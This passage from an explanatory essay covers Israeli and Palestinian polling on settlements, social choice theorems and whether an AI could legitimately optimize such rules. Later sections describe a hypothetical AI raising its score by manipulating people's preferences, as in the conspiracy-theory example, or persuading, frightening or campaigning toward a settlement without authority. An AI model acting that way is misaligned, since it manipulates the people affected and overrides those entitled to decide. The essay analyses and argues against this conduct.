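| West Bank Palestinians, INSS, reported by Yohanan | 27 | 26 Palestinian with no permanent Jewish presence, 22 binational, 17 Palestinian with Jews allowed | 65 | Yes |
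| Palestinians, JMCC, reported by i24NEWS | 47.9 | 21.7 binational, 18.6 Palestinian | 40.3 | No |

In the Geneva Initiative's figures, more Israelis want one state than two, but four fifths of those who want one state want Palestinians to have fewer rights. Many of them would probably abandon "one state" if it meant equality, so reporting only the totals would be badly misleading. Merging the INSS options would also mislead, because it would combine people who want shared citizenship with people who want the Jews to leave.

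Splitting the two-state option could make it lose. If the Geneva Initiative had offered one version with a divided Jerusalem and one without, and supporters of two states had split evenly between them, each version would have had 14.3 percent, and the unequal single state would have won with 24.8 percent.

Approval questions largely avoid this problem because someone who likes both versions can support both. This is a good reason to prefer the joint poll's format to a single choice when the number of versions is arbitrary.

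### Changing the wording

The same Geneva Initiative survey asked Israelis about a two-state agreement in which the Palestinian state would have no military, Israel would supervise the security arrangements, and refugees would have no right of return to Israel. Support was 45.4 percent and opposition 36.5 percent, so 55 percent of those with an opinion were in favour. Yet only 28.6 percent of the same sample had picked two states as their preferred solution.

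In April, 66 percent of West Bank Palestinians told the Geneva Initiative that they would accept a negotiated state. They and the Israeli majority had each accepted roughly their own side's version of the agreement, so the two results do not show a double majority for the same terms. The Israelis' question did not mention the 1967 borders, and the Palestinians' question, as summarised, did not mention demilitarisation or giving up the right of return. When the joint pollsters asked about a state without heavy weapons in 2024, 11 percent of Palestinians supported it.

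Pooled support is lower when the question is worded differently. It is 40 percent in the joint poll, but the Gallup figures that Rosenberg reported imply 28 percent support for a Palestinian state beside Israel, assuming Gazans held the same views as other Palestinians.

A count of this kind should therefore use only answers to one text that both publics have read in full. The peace package comes closest, though its wording differs slightly between the two sides. It gets about 37 percent in the pooled count, only three points less than the general idea of two states.

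### What approval shares hide

An approval share does not distinguish mild dislike from dread. In the July survey by INSS, 39 percent of Israeli Jews named a binational state with full Palestinian citizenship as the main threat to Israel, while 46 percent of Arab citizens named annexation without citizenship. Among the whole Israeli public, 24 percent named two states and 24 percent named annexation, so a rule that chose the outcome the fewest people saw as the main threat would rank those two outcomes equally.

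Approval figures also don't show which of two acceptable settlements a person prefers. This matters little for annexation's lead over two states among Israeli Jews. In 2024, 36 percent supported annexation but neither democratic alternative, and only 21 percent supported two states. Annexation therefore led among Jews who supported at least one of the two, even if everyone who supported both preferred two states. But 34 percent supported neither annexation nor a democratic alternative, and their votes could have decided a direct contest.

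The Palestinian result is less certain. About three quarters of those who supported a Palestinian-ruled unequal state in 2024 also supported a democratic alternative, and nobody asked which they preferred. If most of them preferred the unequal state, it could beat a two-state solution head to head even though fewer people approved of it. The single-choice polls make that unlikely, since the two-state solution came first in all of them, though by only one point in the INSS survey.

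### A Condorcet cycle

Approval totals can also hide a majority that prefers another option to the winner. Suppose 100 voters fall into three groups with these invented rankings.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 who most want partition | Two states | Equal single state | Status quo |
| 25 who refuse to divide the land | Equal single state | Status quo | Two states |
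| 35 who most want to keep things as they are | Status quo | Two states | Equal single state |

In head-to-head votes, two states beats the equal single state 75 to 25, the equal single state beats the status quo 65 to 35, and the status quo beats two states 60 to 40. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. Every voter has a consistent ranking, but whichever option the group adopts, a majority would prefer a different one.

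The order of the votes then determines the result. If the voters first choose between the two settlements and then compare the winner with the status quo, the status quo wins. If they first compare two states with the status quo and then compare the winner with the equal single state, the equal single state wins. Parliaments often settle the details of a bill before voting on whether to pass it, which in a cycle like this one would favour the status quo.

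If everyone approved of their first two choices, the totals would be 75 for two states, 65 for the equal single state and 60 for the status quo. Two states would win clearly, and the figures would not show that 60 people preferred the status quo.

The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities do not cycle if the options fit on a single line and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. With three options, this means that nobody ranks the middle one last. Israeli opinion doesn't seem to fit this pattern. In the INSS survey, large groups named each of the three outcomes, two states, annexation and a binational state, as the main threat. If people rank the outcome they consider the main threat last, no outcome can be the middle one. Black's result then can't rule out a cycle, but this doesn't prove that one exists. Pollsters would have to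 ask people for complete rankings to find out.

### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. There are at least two voters, and their number is finite. The rule must work for every possible combination of rankings and always produce a consistent order, with ties allowed but no cycles. It must also meet two conditions:

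- If every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- The collective order of any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.

Arrow proved that every such rule has a dictator, a voter whose preference between any two options always becomes the collective preference.

The voters can also be whole peoples. Suppose Israelis rank the status quo first, two states second and an equal single state third, while Palestinians rank two states first, an equal single state second and the status quo third. An even-handed rule might declare a tie whenever the two peoples disagree. The status quo then ties with both two states and the equal single state. But both peoples prefer two states to the equal single state, so two states must rank higher, and the status quo can't tie with both. Always breaking ties in favour of the same people would remove the contradiction,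 but it would make that people a dictator. Arrow's theorem shows that any rule meeting all his other conditions has a dictator.

This rules out a perfect ranking procedure, but it doesn't make every procedure equally bad. Head-to-head majority voting fails only when there is a cycle. The points method in the earlier seven-voter example always gives an order, but a losing option can affect which of the others wins. A double majority does not rank all the settlements, and leaves the default in place when the peoples disagree.

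The theorem also doesn't apply to approvals or to Harsanyi's sum of utilities, because both use information that rankings don't contain. But two people with the same ranking may approve of different numbers of options, and nobody has measured Israeli and Palestinian utilities on a common scale. The theorem doesn't cover a choice between only two options either, where May's theorem supports majority rule.

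### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In 1973 and 1975, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved another theorem, about honest voting. It covers any rule that picks exactly one winner from voters' rankings without using chance, accepts every possible ranking and allows at least three options to win. Under such a rule, either the same voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win, or in at least one situation a voter can get a result they prefer by reporting a false ranking.

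In the cycle example, two states wins a plurality vote with 40 votes if everyone votes honestly. This is the worst outcome for the 25 who refuse to divide the land. If they vote for the status quo, it wins with 60, and they get their second choice. The 40 who want partition might expect this and vote for an equal single state, which they prefer to the status quo, so each group's best vote depends on what it expects the others to do.

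The theorem shows that a voter can sometimes benefit from submitting a false ranking, but not how often. With millions of voters, a single ballot almost never changes the result, though a party that can direct its supporters could benefit by having many of them submit false rankings. Respondents to the joint polls have little to gain by lying about their rankings, because no settlement follows from their answers. If a settlement did depend on their answers, respondents might rank the options differently, and the existing polls would then be a poor guide to those rankings.

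The theorem does not apply to a yes-or-no vote on one settlement, because only two results are possible. Nobody can gain by voting against the result they prefer, whether the rule is a pooled count or a double majority. The contest is then over which settlement is put to a vote. With the 100 voters in the cycle example, a pooled referendum would reject two states by 60 to 40 and approve an equal single state by 65 to 35, even though 75 of them prefer two states to the equal single state.

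## Whether an AI could be justified in optimizing any of these rules

Suppose an AI system has the September 2026 poll figures and the rules described so far. It could report that a two-state settlement leads a pooled count and that no settlement wins a double majority. It could advise a foreign ministry on what to propose. Or it could try to bring about a settlement, for example by running a persuasion campaign or deciding where aid money goes.

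To report honestly, the system needs accurate figures and a clear account of the choices behind them, so that anyone who would have chosen a different electorate or default can redo the calculation. To advise well, it also has to know what the ministry wants and point out where its advice depends on a disputed choice. The ministry remains free to reject that advice. Acting requires much more. The system would need a defensible aim and permission from someone entitled to give it, because families in Gaza and Sderot would live with the result even if they had never heard of the system.

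Advice given to enough people can come close to action. A chatbot that helped millions of Israelis and Palestinians decide how to vote in a referendum could change the outcome through its advice alone.

### The case for an explicit rule

An AI that many people use will affect the conflict whatever its makers intend. It has to use some name for the West Bank, and it has to either help or refuse when a user wants to draft a petition for annexation. Each of these choices slightly favours some outcome. A written rule at least lets people inspect what the system favours, test the rule on hypothetical cases and object to it.

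*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about how developers train language models. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices and score every answer, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the raters disagree, this process aggregates their preferences, usually without anyone having chosen a rule for doing so.

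Conitzer and colleagues want developers to decide openly who gives feedback and how to combine it. They propose having a panel rank each set of answers and combining the rankings by a stated voting rule. They also propose predicting how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combining the predictions for a simulated population that matches the real one. With the second method, a developer could give Israelis and Palestinians equal weight even if nine in ten raters were Israeli.

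*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every way of training on preferences implies some collective decision rule. In *Differential Voting* (2026), An, Nakshbandi and Du designed training objectives that match different voting rules, so developers can choose a rule deliberately.

All this is a good case for making the rule explicit, but a much weaker case for optimizing it. Similarly, a newspaper can't avoid some slant and should probably disclose it, but disclosing it wouldn't entitle the newspaper to rig an election.

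### How the choice of raters decides the result

In standard RLHF, the scoring model gives answers a and b the scores r(a) and r(b), and assumes that a rater prefers a with probability

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree and the scoring model has no information about who made each choice, its scores rank the answers by Borda count. Here, an answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the others, which is another form of the points method from the earlier seven-voter example.

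In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that ranking answers by their best-fitting scores produces the same order as ranking them by their actual average win rates. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one, and an answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against the same rivals.

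Suppose raters compare three answers to a question about the future of the West Bank. In this invented example, every Israeli rater ranks annexation first, two states second and an equal single state last, and every Palestinian rater ranks them in the reverse order. The table shows each answer's average win rate in percent.

| Recommended settlement | 60 Israeli and 40 Palestinian raters | 50 of each | 40 Israeli and 60 Palestinian raters |
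| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annexation | **60** | 50 | 40 |
| Two states | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal single state | 40 | 50 | **60** |

Each person's preferences are the same in every column. Only the mix of raters the developer hires differs, and that determines which settlement the model learns to recommend. With equal numbers of Israeli and Palestinian raters, the three answers tie. If all the raters lived in a third country, neither Israelis' nor Palestinians' views would count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training on the pooled choices of unrepresentative contractors doesn't optimize society's preferences.

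The wording of the answers can affect the result as much as the raters do. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer annexation to two states, and these are the only two answers. The developer then adds a clumsier version of the two-state answer, which everyone likes slightly less than the original. The original two-state answer now wins 45 percent of its comparisons with annexation and all of its comparisons with the clumsy copy, an average of 72.5 percent. Annexation still averages 55 percent, so two states comes first. Language models produce many near-copies like this, so Conitzer and colleagues consider the Borda count's sensitivity to them important.

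Many developers replace the raters' individual choices with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces a different rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. Annexation beats both two-state answers by 55 to 45, so it comes first again, and a routine data-processing decision would have changed the recommended settlement.

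The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a scoring model free to give each answer any score, so it doesn't describe every real chatbot. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a proof that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if only one person judges each comparison. Either way, the makeup of the raters affects the outcome.

Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which helps most users slightly and hurts the poorer ones badly. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison from each rater isn't enough to distinguish people who are indifferent from people who are evenly split and feel strongly. Developers could partly fix this by collecting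 two comparisons from each rater, which can be enough under some conditions.

If raters know that their answers will influence a settlement, they also have a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. The first rater can pull the average down from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. Using the median would prevent this. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that nobody can manipulate by lying. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one rater by lot and follows that person's ranking, but that person could be someone who wants the other side expelled.

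### Why a good rule for answers can be a bad rule for borders

The maximal lottery, one of the more promising methods that Halpern and colleagues describe, also uses chance. When majority preferences form a cycle, it gives each option a probability, chosen so that no other option or lottery has a majority advantage over the chosen lottery on average. In the earlier cycle of 100 voters, each option's probability equals the winning margin between the other two, so the status quo gets 50 percent, two states 30 percent and an equal single state 20 percent.

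Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, among rules that use only anonymous comparisons, this method comes closest to the best possible guarantee against losing total welfare. It suits a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times, since its users would together see a range of views. But a settlement between Israelis and Palestinians would be drawn only once, and half a million settlers are unlikely to leave their homes, or Palestinians to give up a state, because of a random number.

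Conitzer and colleagues also suggest building several AI systems for groups that disagree, just as diners who can't agree on a restaurant can split up. Israelis and Palestinians could use separate chatbots, but they would both have to live with the same arrangement for Jerusalem.

### A fair rule and an authorized agent

An AI could have a fair rule and excellent data and still have no authority to apply the result. Similarly, a pollster who predicts an election perfectly can't appoint the government, because the official count legally determines the outcome even if the pollster's figures are better.

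The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that people will continue to hold different reasonable beliefs about value, so an AI built on one moral doctrine would impose it on everyone else. He looks for principles that people who disagree could all accept as fair. One source is human rights, which many traditions support for different reasons. Another is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be.

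Both approaches partly help. Someone who didn't know whether they would be born in Tel Aviv or Khan Younis would almost certainly reject a state that denied one people equal rights, and would care a great deal about the worst default. But two people in that position could still disagree about whether two states or a single state with equal rights would be safer.

Gabriel thinks voting and public discussion can add legitimacy, because people have then actively endorsed the principles. He thinks AI systems that make decisions on a national or international scale may need this added legitimacy. He also notes that someone has to decide who votes and how. For Israelis and Palestinians, deciding who votes raises the boundary problem again.

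Consent to a narrow task is easier to get. In 1986 Israel and Egypt agreed to let five arbitrators decide where their border ran at Taba, a small beach resort. The panel ruled for Egypt in 1988, and Israel left the following year. The arbitrators had authority because both governments had given it to them, for one question about border markers. An AI could in principle receive authority in the same way, if both sides agreed on the question, the data, the rule and a way to stop the AI. But agreeing on these for a whole settlement would mean resolving much of the conflict first. Refugees could also object that neither government spoke for them.

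Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) and reject aggregate preferences as a target even for a well-meaning AI. They treat the preferences developers collect as evidence about what people care about. The best way to combine that evidence depends on the purpose, so a rule that works well in training isn't automatically a standard of what is right. They also doubt that one system could calculate what is best for everyone, or that any developer would have an incentive to build an impartial one.

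Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should meet the standards of its role. A good assistant, for example, recognises that some choices are hard, helps the person understand them and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. This fits an adviser to Israeli or Palestinian negotiators well. But an assistant to an Israeli planning office could serve its user faithfully while helping to expand settlements, unless its standards also protect people outside the office. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do want assistants to respect other people's values and sometimes refuse requests that would cause harm, but someone still has to make the political decision about what counts as harm.

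### Raising the score by changing what people want

If an AI's score depends on how many people support a settlement, it can raise the score by improving the settlement or by changing what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. The AI loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each later one, because the first has changed what he wants. Over more than two rounds, the highest-scoring policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

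An AI that maximized support for its chosen settlement would have the same incentive. It could raise support by correcting false beliefs about the other side, which seems fine, but also by frightening people and wearing down their hopes. It could also encourage opponents to emigrate, or make the default worse so that people would accept almost anything else.

Scoring the AI by people's original preferences doesn't remove the incentive to influence them. If Bob believed in conspiracy theories at the start, the AI would score best by always showing him more of them, which would keep him a believer. Similarly, an AI scored by the views that Israelis and Palestinians held in September 2026, after years of war, could score higher by preserving those views, even if people would otherwise have changed their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of handling changing preferences.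 All of them either rewarded some undesirable influence or made the AI so cautious that in many settings it should do nothing, which in this conflict would leave the default in place.

AI systems are already persuasive enough for this to be a practical concern. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main ones, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

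Among people who began as opponents, 48 percent supported the proposal after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. If an AI could persuade the same share of everyone who didn't already support two states, pooled support would rise from 40 to about 69 percent. The same AI could instead raise Israeli Jewish support for annexation from 42 to about 70 percent. A majority produced this way would mostly reflect which settlement the AI had argued for.

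Those figures are certainly too high as a forecast. British participants had little at stake, nobody argued for the other side, and some opponents might have changed their answers anyway. People also resist pressure on things they hold sacred. But the study gives no reason to think political persuasion needs a brilliant speaker. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with coached debaters, which suggests that its advantage came mainly from supplying more information faster.

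### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how its models behave. OpenAI wants its models to be objective by default and to avoid steering users with an agenda. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the aim of "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says ChatGPT shouldn't have a political bias in any direction.

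Users can change some of this. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, covers an earlier version of the Spec in which objectivity was a user-level default, so a user could ask for a one-sided essay. Under that version, models were not supposed to help with targeted manipulation of political views.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), compares the company's model Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people across political divides, and asks it not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues by default. Since early 2024, Anthropic has also trained its models to avoid rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views, and to avoid strong partisan stances where reasonable people can disagree. It warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

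Neither company asks its models to pick a settlement for Israelis and Palestinians, and both companies' rules would count against an AI campaigning for one. The rules give much less guidance on what neutrality requires. The International Court of Justice treats the West Bank as occupied, and Israel's government disputes this. A model sides with the court if it states the finding as fact, but gives some support to Israel's position if it presents the matter as open. Someone has to decide whether reasonable people can disagree about the West Bank's status.

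### Different answers in Hebrew and Arabic

Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel tested whether a model's answers about this conflict depend on the language of the question. They repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular air strikes, in Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes and in Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish ones. Across the two conflicts, the estimates were about a third lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked. The output also sometimes included denials that an attack had happened. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the gap may be a different size in current models.

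In 2025 the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta how far they agreed with statements about Jews and Israel. It reported bias against both in all four models. Meta objected that people normally ask models open questions instead of making them choose an answer from a list. The result also depends on which answers the League considered unbiased, and a Palestinian organisation would probably have marked some of them differently.

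More recently, *Same violence, different answer* (2026) compared how AI systems respond in different languages to women whose partners control them. Women writing in Hebrew got some of the most protective answers in the study, and women writing in Arabic some of the least protective. The models recognised the control about as often in Arabic, but did less to counter the women's self-blame. The study suggests that safety training in English carries over to Hebrew better than to Arabic. If that is right, an AI serving both peoples could treat them unequally even while following one written policy.

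### Acting only on what both peoples accept

An AI with a more modest aim could avoid these disputes by acting only on proposals that majorities of both Israelis and Palestinians support. This would stop either people from using it against the other.

No settlement in the September 2026 *Pulse* meets this test, so the AI would do nothing and the present situation would continue. But in ALLMEP's polling, large majorities of both peoples could at least accept a regional deal with a Palestinian state, and if the AI used those answers, it could start working toward that deal. Whoever chose the question would therefore decide whether the AI left the occupation in place or worked for a Palestinian state.

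### Keeping options open

An AI could instead try to prevent anything irreversible, so that Israelis and Palestinians can decide later. Whether this is neutral depends on how the AI counts options. Suppose five outcomes are still possible: two states, a confederation, a single state with equal rights, a single state dominated by Israelis, and a single state dominated by Palestinians. A new block of Israeli settlements might rule out two of these and a signed two-state agreement would rule out four, so an AI that simply counted options would oppose the agreement more strongly than the settlements.

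The aim of keeping options open makes more sense if the AI opposes only irreversible steps that one side takes without the other's consent. It would then resist settlement expansion, which most Israeli Jews support. That position is defensible given the court's opinion, but the AI would still be taking a side. Keeping options open also does little for people in Gaza, who cannot recover the years they lose to waiting.

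### Reducing harms that both sides condemn

Almost everyone condemns the killing of children, so an AI could try to reduce deaths without favouring any settlement. Reducing deaths is the most promising of the three aims, but people who condemn a harm in general may disagree about particular cases. Very few West Bankers, for example, believe Hamas committed war crimes in the October 2023 attack.

The AI would also have to trade some deaths against others. Suppose closing a crossing would prevent eight Israeli deaths from attacks but cause five Palestinian patients to die because they couldn't reach a hospital. An AI that minimized total deaths would close the crossing, while one that refused to increase either people's deaths would keep it open. An AI that relied on casualty estimates that varied with language could get even the total wrong.

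A larger bias comes from the harms the AI would ignore. Most Palestinians see life under military rule as a serious harm, but many Israelis consider that rule necessary for their security. Many Israelis fear losing a Jewish state, which many Palestinians would not regard as a harm. An AI that counted only what both sides condemn would give neither any weight. It would accept a quiet occupation in which nobody died, which favours the side that already has a state and an army.

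Narrow tasks within this aim are easier to defend. In September 2024 Israel and Hamas paused fighting in parts of Gaza so that health workers could vaccinate more than half a million children against polio. An AI could plan the routes and timing of such a campaign under an agreement both sides had already made. Someone could still object that a pause gave the enemy time to regroup, but the AI would not be deciding whether the vaccinations were worth that risk.
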